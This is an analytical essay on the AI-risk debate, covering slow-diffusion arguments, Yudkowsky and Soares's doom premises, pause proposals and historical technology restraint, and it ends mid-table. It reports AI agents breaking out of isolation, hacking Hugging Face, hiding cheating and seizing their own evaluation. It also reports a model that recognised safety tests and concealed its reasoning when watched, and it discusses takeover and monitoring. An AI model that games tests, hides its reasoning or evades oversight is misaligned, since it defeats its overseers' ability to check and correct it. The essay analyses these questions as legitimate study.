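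Resilience is also expensive. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have been reluctant to invest in it, partly because new rules for a few AI companies are easier to justify than changes across society. They warn that without heavy investment now, governments may later have to impose extraordinary restrictions, which would cost more and work less well. By "extraordinary" they mean measures that address harms nobody has yet seen, burden companies for what criminals might do with their products, or bypass the normal legislative process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be.

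In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation to work on these problems and wrote that adapting to advanced AI would require "dramatic institutional change". They therefore disagree with people who want drastic measures less about how much to do than about whether to start with AI developers or with everyone else.

### Attackers do not have to wait

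Slow diffusion gives little protection against someone who wants to do harm. Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the labour market but not their view of the risks. He argues that AI is abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that its makers did not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary limits on what companies can release. In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps defenders more than attackers.

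Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help defenders in computer security, who can use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers exploit them. Google has used language models this way to test open-source software. But every hospital, water company and small business that runs the software then has to install the fix, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect such organisations to change slowly. They mention that air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology. If they are right about institutions, attackers could have a long time to exploit a flaw before the fix is installed, which strengthens the case for delaying a model's release while defenders use it. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, and think that voluntary testing before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare.

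A cyberattack in July 2026 gave both sides some evidence. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages although they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents did this harm during an evaluation, before any customer was involved, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that AI's risks come mainly from deploying it.

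The response to the attack fits their view better. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reported that safeguards on American models had hindered Hugging Face's defence. As with the fraudulent email, a safeguard that blocks hacking can also block someone trying to stop it. This is one company's account of one attack, but it supports giving trusted defenders access to models with fewer restrictions.

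Biological weapons are a harder case for resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop attackers when they buy materials, for instance by using AI to screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences. They point out that information about such weapons is already available online and that the same checks would work whether or not attackers use AI. The checks would be worth having under any view of AI, but if an attacker got past them, a new disease could spread much faster than anyone could develop and distribute a vaccine. Limiting the damage would therefore be far harder than restoring a hacked computer.

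### What if AI companies adopt it first?

AI companies face almost none of the usual obstacles to diffusion. They know the technology well, the law places few limits on how they use it internally, and they can put a new model to work as soon as they have trained it. Because they also develop AI, using it helps them build better AI. AI Futures Project expects this to start a loop of recursive self-improvement, probably within two to ten years of 2025, and the resulting systems to be capable enough to overcome many other bottlenecks. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed supports the first part of this argument.

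Narayanan doesn't think the second part follows. In his lecture, he separated four achievements that people often treat as one: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argued that none of them implies any of the others. Curing a disease, for example, takes clinical trials that can last 10 to 15 years and involve thousands of patients, and a company can't speed those up by improving its model. Other tasks have limits that no intelligence can overcome. Nobody will predict the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny errors in the starting data grow until the forecast is useless.

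Narayanan also complained that "recursive self-improvement" covers very different things. At one extreme, an AI system generates many small changes to a model's design, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work, which researchers have done in some form for years. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas go into its development. He expects AI to improve quickly at things a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, and much more slowly at original research.

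There is some evidence for this. His team gave AI agents a few thousand dollars each and research questions that human teams had already answered but not yet published. The researchers who had spent months on those questions then judged the results. In the first two cases, which Kirgis and colleagues reported in July 2026, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this in *At a glance* that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. But two cases are very few, and models are improving so fast that this conclusion may soon be out of date.

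The argument that external limits will slow AI's effects is strongest for medicine and for anything that people have to build or approve. It is much weaker for hacking, where an attacker can test an idea immediately and without anyone's permission. A system could therefore become very dangerous well before it could cure cancer. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by both groups, the *AI 2027* side predicts that progress will stay continuous but accelerate rapidly around the time AI automates AI research. If so, institutions could fall behind even without a sudden jump in progress.

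Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Evidence against these predictions could come fairly soon. The Forecasting Research Institute has found that language models already forecast better than the median member of the public, and a simple extrapolation of its data suggests they will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. To refute the forecasting prediction, the models would then have to become meaningfully better than those forecasters. On persuasion, experiments have found AI better than people at winning debates, but these experiments don't test the claim directly, because changing your mind in a debate doesn't require acting against your own interests.

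In a footnote to their 2025 guide, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In their original essay, they had treated recursive self-improvement as a distant prospect. By November 2026, they listed it among the subjects on which society needs better evidence.

### Doubters who still want AI redirected

People who expect AI to resemble electricity may still dislike where it is heading. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power matter more than the catastrophes that dominate the debate. The Industrial Revolution was normal in their sense, and it brought harsh working conditions and exploitation to growing cities.

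Daron Acemoglu thinks companies are building the wrong kind of AI, which is one reason he expects AI to add so little to productivity. He and Simon Johnson argue in their 2023 book *Power and Progress* that new technology doesn't automatically raise wages. It does so when it makes workers more productive or creates new tasks for them, and both depend on what people choose to build. A self-service checkout does neither, and it saves the shop some money mostly by getting customers to do the cashier's work. Acemoglu would prefer tools that give nurses, teachers and electricians reliable expert information when they face an unfamiliar problem.

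Acemoglu blames this partly on taxes. In 2020 he, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25 percent or more but equipment and software at about 5 percent. Suppose a worker costs $100 before tax and a machine that does the same work costs $110. Hiring the worker uses fewer resources, but after tax the worker costs $125 and the machine $115.50, so the company buys the machine. Acemoglu wants to tax labour and machines more equally, fund research into tools that complement workers, and reduce the power of the largest technology companies.

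These changes would redirect AI without slowing it much, and the case for them doesn't depend on any view about superintelligence. But a government can't easily tell which tools will help workers, since the same language model can advise a nurse or let a clinic employ fewer nurses. Unlike subsidies for "pro-worker" research, changing the tax rates doesn't require officials to pick the right inventions.

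The AI Now Institute in New York and AlgorithmWatch in Berlin focus on holding companies and governments accountable for the systems they use today. AI Now argues that talk of machines as capable as people helps AI companies win public money and avoid scrutiny. Yet in 2023 it joined two other groups in proposing that companies have to prove a system is not harmful before releasing it, which is close to what many people who fear superintelligence want. Narayanan and Kapoor, who share much of AI Now's worry about corporate power, reject this approach because they think nobody can establish most of AI's risks before people start using it.

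Companies can make accountability difficult by restricting outside researchers' access to data, as AlgorithmWatch found with Instagram. Its volunteers installed a browser add-on that recorded which posts the app showed them, and AlgorithmWatch concluded that pictures of people showing bare skin were more likely to appear. It ended the project in 2021 after Facebook, which owned Instagram, objected that the project broke the platform's rules. AlgorithmWatch has since campaigned for researchers to have a legal right to such data. METR had a similar problem with Anthropic's redactions.

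## Why do some expect catastrophe, and do they think action is useless?

Adapting to AI gradually only works if people can notice mistakes and correct them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody could correct a mistake with superintelligence, because it would kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied alignment for two decades, and Soares is its president. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the best-known case for expecting a catastrophe. It depends on three premises:

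- Training does not fix a system's goals precisely.
- A superintelligence with other goals would have the means to displace humans, and a reason to do it.
- People would get no second try.

In this argument, an AI can have a "goal" without having feelings or consciousness. Kraus (2025) explains in his review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, that Yudkowsky and Soares describe the chess program Stockfish as "wanting" to win because it defends its pieces and sets traps until it wins. They expect AI companies to build systems that pursue goals in this sense, because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle isn't very useful.

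### Does training produce the goals developers intend?

Developers can check a model's outputs, but they can't read its weights well enough to tell what goal produced those outputs. Several goals might lead to the same good behaviour during training but very different behaviour later.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who survived and had children, and a taste for sugar and fat helped because such food was nourishing and scarce. But people ended up liking the taste itself, and once they had the technology, they invented junk food. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that "you don't get what you train for" and that, for a similar reason, AI's helpfulness today probably won't carry over to the future.

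MIRI's *The Problem* distinguishes outer alignment, which means choosing the right goal for a system, from inner alignment, which means getting the system to adopt whatever goal is chosen. MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem because developers have no reliable way to put a particular goal into a model or verify that it's there.

The best objection is that training is not much like evolution. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, point out that natural selection can only change genes, which contain nothing that a person learns during life, while training changes every weight in the network directly. They think training is closer to how a person learns. For example, someone who grows up where everybody considers lending money at interest immoral will very likely think so too.

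They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no testable predictions about the systems that exist now. If a model behaves badly, that confirms the theory, and if it behaves well, it may only be playing a role. This is a serious weakness in a theory that supports such drastic conclusions. (All three critics work at Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.)

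But their comparison with upbringing is less reassuring than they suggest. Plenty of people whose parents taught them to be honest still cheat when the reward is large and they don't expect to be caught. Training would have to work more reliably than upbringing does, and on a system more powerful than any person.

### Could a superintelligence displace humans?

Nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to interfere. A superintelligence could therefore have a reason to take control even if it hated no one. To illustrate how it might succeed, MIRI suggests imagining a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as humans, and so do about 200 years' worth of thinking every week.

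Kraus objects that intelligence isn't the same as power. New weapons require experiments, and experiments take time. Suppose a weapons project normally takes ten years, nine of thinking and one of experiments. Thinking 10,000 times as fast would cut the nine years to about eight hours, but the experiments would still take a year, so the whole project would go about ten times as fast. That could still be enough to win a war, but people would have a year to notice.

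People can also make a takeover harder. Kraus suggests improving security at AI companies and biology laboratories, and using cheap models to continuously monitor more capable ones. By the time superintelligence arrives, there may also be billions of other capable AI agents that could help stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people couldn't steer those agents either, so the agents might cooperate with each other and leave humans out.

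These defences would matter most against systems that are only somewhat better than people. They would probably do much less against the system Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, one smarter than all of humanity together. The danger under the second premise therefore depends on how long AI stays between those two levels.

### Would there be a second try?

Engineers can safely test alignment methods only on systems too weak to take over, but the methods then have to work on the first system that could. In a review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler compares this to landing on Mars. Engineers on Earth can only approximate Martian conditions, and NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, which cost more than a hundred million dollars, apparently because the real landing differed from the tests. Unlike Mars, a superintelligence could also make the tests misleading by behaving well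 until it no longer had to.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that a sharp line separates "before" from "after". They expect AI systems to pass through many intermediate levels of power, like that of Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. People could observe and fix problems at each level. The security expert Zack Korman made a similar argument in Shapira's *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*. He expects lesser disasters to give people plenty of chances to learn, and to stop developing superintelligence if they need to.

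This is probably the strongest objection to the whole argument, but it gets weaker the faster AI progresses. If companies release a new model every four months, ten years of progress would give them 30 models to learn from. If automated research fit the same progress into one year, they would have either three models to learn from or 30 models with about 12 days for each.

### How sure does the argument make anyone?

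The catastrophe requires all three premises to be true. If they were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance of all three would be 51 percent. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments don't respond aggressively. To reach that figure by the same arithmetic, each premise would have to be about 97 percent likely, and the objections are too strong to justify that much confidence. But even if each premise had only a 50 percent chance of being true, the chance of all three would be 12.5 percent, which is still a terrible risk to take with everyone's lives.

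Their conclusion is also conditional on somebody building superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding. MIRI thinks safe methods probably exist in principle, although finding them could take several generations of researchers. It wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it would be safe. As a first step, it proposes an "off switch", in which governments would track advanced chips, confine frontier development to a limited number of monitored sites and agree in advance on how to shut it down. MIRI says this would also be useful in smaller emergencies.

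### What AI agents did in 2026

The closest thing to a real test so far is the July attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was evaluating. The agents disobeyed instructions, covered up cheating, and eventually controlled the computers running their own evaluation. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them.

Paul Christiano considers this very close to how a takeover would begin. He co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and later ran AI safety at the US government's main AI agency. In his November lectures, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he argued that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes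 learn to cheat more cleverly. In his view, the July attack lacked agents that treated humans as obstacles and aimed to take over completely.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that there is little evidence the agents acted of their own volition, and attributes their actions to learned tactics. This fairly corrects some of the news coverage, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares, because a system can win without volition, as the chess engine Stockfish does.

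The attack supports the first premise, because the agents did things that OpenAI had not intended. It counts against the third, at least for now, because people discovered the attack, contained the agents and investigated, and OpenAI then paused some of its training. People got a second try because these agents were far too weak to prevent one.

There is also a lot of evidence that AI behaves well. Millions of people use it every day in situations its developers never trained it for, and rarely if ever catch it plotting against them. Barnett and colleagues add that models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept finding and fixing problems.

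However, good behaviour in a test is only reassuring if the model doesn't know it is being tested. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that GPT-6 Astra recognised about half the time that it was taking a safety test. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. These findings make the favourable test results less informative, though they don't mean that Astra is hiding anything.

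AI companies are more optimistic. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in late November that with the right choices people can make AI's risks "very small". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Mowshowitz agrees that careful engineering solves most of the problems with today's systems, but does not think it will be enough for superintelligence.

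The companies are mostly counting on AI to do the alignment research for superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI capable of solving the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell a correct solution from a wrong one. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system capable enough to help but not capable enough to kill everyone. AI has improved fastest on work a computer can check, so it could be very good at finding ways to catch models cheating, for example, but much less helpful in predicting what a superintelligence would do once nobody could stop it.

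### Christiano's forecast and his call for a pause

In an interview published on 16 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Paul Christiano how likely AI was to take over or disempower humanity within the next 6 to 12 months (Patel, 2026). Christiano said it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year, and significantly higher if developers didn't slow down to take precautions. He thought there was about a one-in-three chance that developers would have superintelligence within a year on the current trajectory.

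Christiano said in his lectures that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would make a takeover "something like a coin flip". These figures are consistent. If superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year and a takeover follows half the time, the risk is about 17 percent. But he also said that any figure is somebody's subjective opinion, because there is no quantitative model or comparable set of past events to base it on.

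Christiano's views have changed a lot. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, an earlier interview with Patel, his timelines were 15 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. He says AI has moved much faster than he expected. The recent evidence that most changed his mind was AI's performance in mathematics and computer science, along with METR's report on Anthropic.

The most disputed part of his account is how an incident like the one in July could grow into a takeover. Agents that had seized control of their own evaluation would have a reason to hide it, and much more capable agents might have to control the whole company to keep it hidden. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds this plausible but lists several ways it could end better. The agents might stop once they got their high score, they might decide that going further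 was too risky, or people might notice in time.

Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. After METR's report, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project changed his median date for AI that can do all AI research from about 2030 to 2027, according to Mowshowitz. Even Ege Erdil, one of the three critics at Mechanize, gives a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote *AI 2027* with Lifland and others, puts the chance above 50 percent. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference was not huge and that society needs a plan in either case.

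Christiano wants the companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models' weights and their research secrets from theft. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, describes this as a pause on certain kinds of algorithmic progress. The reason to pause now is that bad security would make a later pause much harder. If a company stopped because its newest model was dangerous and China then stole that model, waiting would become too risky, because the company would be in a close race with a developer who might be less careful.

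### Can anyone stop it?

People can predict a catastrophe without believing that no feasible action would prevent it. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the classic argument that nobody could stop AI's development. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He argued that advances in automation give a country or company such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning an advance would only let someone else get it first.

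Vinge's argument works for technologies that benefit whoever has them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders, so a government that believed them would have no reason to race to build it first. The argument therefore applies mainly when some leaders doubt the danger or trust their own engineers to control the system, as many now do.

Vinge also thought people had some power over the outcome. He wrote that we have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" and to make things happen in ways that are less harmful than others.

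Yudkowsky has sounded more fatalistic than that. On April Fools' Day 2022, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" and called survival "unattainable". *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the post, notes that he said much the same on other days, so most of it was probably serious. But he did not tell people to give up. He measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, so doubling a tiny chance of survival would count as much as doubling an even tinier one. The reply recommends thinking like a card player who is losing badly but keeps looking for the few draws that could still win.

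MIRI's work has since moved further from fatalism. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research MIRI started in 2017 had "largely failed", according to MIRI's 2024 strategy update. MIRI then made public communication and policy change its top priority, Harlan (2024) reported in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*. It had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about other ways to avoid a disaster.

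The economist Noah Smith made a newer case for fatalism in November 2026 on his blog, Noahpinion. He argues that if an intelligence explosion is possible, slowing AI down would only delay it. Halving the pace of progress might move the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Preventing it would take a complete halt. Smith thinks people could organise a slowdown if they were scared enough, but he doesn't believe they could organise a halt. He also expects an explosion to outpace alignment research immediately, so the extra years wouldn't make it safe.

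Smith is closer to fatalism than Yudkowsky, but he attributes the belief that an explosion would be catastrophic to other people.

### When would extra years help?

Whether Smith is right depends on what people could do with the extra time. Suppose, for illustration, that making superintelligence safe takes a fixed number of years of work, starting now, and that the chance of a catastrophe is 5 percent if the work is finished by the time superintelligence arrives and 50 percent if it isn't. Suppose also that superintelligence is two years away at the present pace and four years away at half that pace. With a ten-year halt, followed by a return to the present pace, it would be twelve years away.

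| Years of safety work needed | Risk at the present pace (2 years) | Risk at half the pace (4 years) | Risk with a ten-year halt (12 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 8 | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 30 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Average, if all four are equally likely | 39% | 28% | 16% |

Slowing down helps only if the extra years are the ones in which people finish the work. If $T$ is the number of years needed, halving the pace reduces the risk by

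$$(0.50-0.05)\times P(2<T\le 4)$$

With a one-in-four chance that $T$ is between two and four years, the chance of a catastrophe falls by about 11 percentage points. Most people would value that reduction highly, though Smith calls a few extra years "small potatoes".

He would be right if $T$ were certainly 1 or certainly 30. Someone who thinks alignment is easy and someone who thinks it will take generations can therefore agree that a short delay is useless. This is why MIRI asks for a halt instead of a slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says that getting the risk very low would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international agreement.

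A halt might also last longer than necessary. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of a permanent halt, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology with such large benefits.

Extra time may also be useless if safety depends on something else, such as how many lessons researchers learn from new models. Suppose they learn one important lesson from each model. At half the pace, new models come half as often, so researchers reach superintelligence with the same number of lessons as before.

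If useful work can only start with the models that come just before superintelligence, a two-year pause now adds no time for it, while slowing the last stage could add a lot. But in an intelligence explosion, that stage might take three months, and halving the pace would add only three more. This is the strongest version of Smith's argument.

Delay could also let a less careful developer get there first. If that brought the risk back to 50 percent, then by the averages in the table, halving the pace would still lower the overall risk as long as the chance of being overtaken was below 50 percent. At a 50 percent chance, the overall risk would be $0.5\times27.5+0.5\times50\approx39$ percent, the same as without delay.

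Christiano's proposal avoids some of these problems. Protecting model weights takes time and does not have to wait for smarter models. It also reduces the chance that a thief will overtake a company that slows down, and it preserves the option of slowing the last stage, when extra time could be most valuable.

Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, says in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safe development requires three things: progress on safety, the ability to measure risk, and the ability to slow down. A delay could therefore be worthwhile even without better alignment methods if it let people find out how dangerous the systems are. Christiano doubts that companies would currently notice in time that things were going wrong.

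### Did the warnings make things worse?

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, denies that delay would lead to better decisions. He thinks American institutions are becoming less competent, so the government might handle superintelligence worse in 2032 than in 2027. That would weaken the case for waiting until politicians are ready, but it matters less for technical work such as securing model weights, which engineers can do even as the government gets worse.

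He also blames the people who warned about superintelligence for speeding up its development. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met one of DeepMind's founders at an event the institute held. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and helped found OpenAI months later. In 2017, Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI. Four years later, Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic, partly because they worried about alignment.

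Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he warned two leading figures in the movement, including the head of MIRI at the time, that their campaign might inspire more AI development. Both thought this entirely plausible, and neither explained why the benefits would be greater. He expects the same mistake with governments, because politicians who come to believe that superintelligence is the key to the future may decide to build it for military purposes instead of stopping it.

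The connections are real, but they don't show how much later the technology would have arrived without them. Google and other large companies also had good researchers, a lot of computing power and strong commercial reasons to build better AI. Landau-Taylor's history is a good reason to think carefully about who will hear a warning and what they will do with it. It gives little support to fatalism, because if he is right, a few writers and donors greatly changed the course of AI development, though in the opposite direction from the one they wanted.

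## Have societies redirected powerful technologies before?

Vinge's argument that nobody can stop a useful technology is partly a claim about history, and there are plenty of apparent counterexamples. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued against inevitability in a July 2025 essay for The Guardian. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists valuable technologies that she thinks people have drastically slowed over safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. One of her best examples is the genetic modification of people, which could make a country more competitive but which countries barely pursue, even without an explicit agreement. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies there.

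Grace also points out that useful technologies can arrive late even when nobody is trying to slow them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Economic incentives are evidently weaker than people often assume. But this doesn't show that anyone could have deliberately held penicillin back once people knew how well it worked.

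### Why an early push can last

Directed technical change is the economic theory of which technologies researchers choose to improve. It assumes that researchers work on what they expect to be profitable and that each discovery builds on earlier ones in the same field. Good evidence supports the first assumption. After oil prices rose in the 1970s, for example, manufacturers of air conditioners went from mainly making them cheaper to making them more energy-efficient.

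Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, apply the theory to an economy that can use clean or dirty energy. Each scientist works on whichever promises more profit. The profit from clean research relative to dirty research is

$$\frac{\Pi_c}{\Pi_d}=\frac{\eta_c}{\eta_d}\times\left(\frac{p_c}{p_d}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}\times\frac{L_c}{L_d}\times\frac{A_c}{A_d}$$

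Here $\eta$ is the chance that research succeeds, $p$ is the price of the energy, $L$ is the number of workers who produce it, $A$ is how advanced the technology is, and $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to machines. The price term favours the backward technology, because its product is scarcer and more expensive. The last two terms favour the advanced one, which has a bigger market and more past research to build on. If clean and dirty energy are good substitutes, the last two terms outweigh the price term. Research then goes to dirty energy because it is more advanced, which widens its lead.

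Suppose clean technology is half as advanced as dirty technology and research is equally likely to succeed in both. If $\alpha$ is one third and the elasticity of substitution is 3, the lower of the two values that Acemoglu and colleagues try, clean research is $0.5^{4/3}\approx0.4$ times as profitable as dirty research. A government would have to multiply the profit from clean research by about 2.5 to attract the scientists. If clean technology then improved by 2 percent a year while dirty technology stood still, it would catch up in 35 years. After that, scientists would choose clean research without a subsidy.

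If the government waited ten years before acting, dirty technology would be 2.4 times as advanced as clean technology, instead of twice as advanced. The subsidy would have to multiply profits by 3.3 at first, and clean technology would take 45 years to catch up.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, delay always makes the switch to clean energy harder, but the size of the loss depends on how much people value the future. In one case, waiting ten years is as bad as permanently losing 8.5 percent of consumption. That case uses a discount rate of 0.1 percent a year, which gives future generations almost the same weight as people alive today. At a rate of 1.5 percent, the loss is only 0.69 percent, and if clean and dirty energy are also poorer substitutes, it is 0.04 percent.

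Temporary government intervention is enough only if clean energy is a good substitute for dirty energy. With $\alpha$ at one third, the elasticity of substitution has to be at least 1.5. Between 1 and 1.5, a subsidy can move all research to clean energy, but dirty energy use keeps growing, so the government has to intervene permanently. Below 1, the economy needs both kinds of energy, and people can avoid an environmental disaster only by ending long-run growth.

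The best policy in the model combines research subsidies with a carbon tax. In one case, a government using only the tax would have to start with a rate 40 times as high. The 2009 working-paper version of the study also included a two-region model, in which regulation in the North alone might prevent a global disaster if the substitute was good enough. This matters for any technology that the whole world is unlikely to agree on.

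Solar power is the best-known real case. Adjusted for inflation, panels cost about $100 per watt in the mid-1970s and well under a dollar by 2020. Governments paid for much of the early research, and in 2000 Germany began to guarantee about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour of solar electricity for twenty years, many times the market price. This enlarged the market, in the model's terms, and manufacturers, most of them eventually in China, built huge factories to supply it. The price fell by roughly a fifth each time the world's total installed capacity doubled. Developers in many countries now build solar plants without a subsidy.

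Nobody knows how cheap panels would have become without these policies, since they were already getting cheaper and the computer-chip industry had improved the methods for processing silicon. Cheap solar power also didn't replace coal quickly, partly because panels produce nothing at night, though storage makes solar a better substitute. The equivalent for AI would be a safer kind of system that could do the same work as a dangerous one. If the safer system did the work much worse, subsidising it would do little to reduce demand for the dangerous one.

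### Four attempts at restraint

Restraint means stopping or limiting a technology directly instead of making an alternative more attractive. Scientists restrained their own work in July 1974, soon after learning to join DNA from different organisms. The biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other used bacteria to copy DNA from animal viruses. No government ordered the pause and nobody inspected laboratories, but no one is known to have broken it.

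Scientists' voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with precautions matched to each experiment's risk, though they kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into rules for the research it funded, and local committees checked compliance. Commercial and scientific competition soon strained the rules. In 1977, a San Francisco laboratory racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The research caused no harm, NIH relaxed the rules within a few years, and human insulin from bacteria went on sale in 1982. The pause therefore had few drawbacks, but it's unclear whether it prevented any harm.

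The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. Twenty-four countries signed it at first, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. It originally aimed to halve the use of CFCs, and later amendments required a complete phase-out. Developing countries got ten extra years and money for the transition. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Governments report their own production, but scientists can check the total by measuring the air. In 2018, they found that somebody was still emitting a banned CFC. They traced much of the gas to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down.

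Countries have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. The chemical company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs but got only around 2 percent of its revenue from them. It stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when American regulation looked unlikely, and resumed in 1986, when regulation looked likely again. The prospect of regulation helped produce the substitute that made complying affordable, much as the theory of directed technical change predicts.

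Nuclear weapons were much harder to redirect. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews their work along with 42 others that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Secrecy didn't work either, because Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bomb.

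The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had a narrower aim. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, and the others, in return for help with civilian nuclear technology, promised not to acquire any. Almost every country joined. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries are not diverting uranium or plutonium from civilian use. They missed a secret programme in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War, and many countries later accepted more intrusive inspections.

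Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them during the 1970s. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty isn't the only reason more countries don't have the bomb, because many that could have built one relied on American protection instead. It also didn't stop the superpowers from building tens of thousands of warheads.

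The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union joined, but the treaty had no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected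 in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. The treaty may have discouraged other countries, but it failed to restrain one of its most important signatories for most of two decades.

### What made the difference?

| Condition | DNA pause | Montreal Protocol | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
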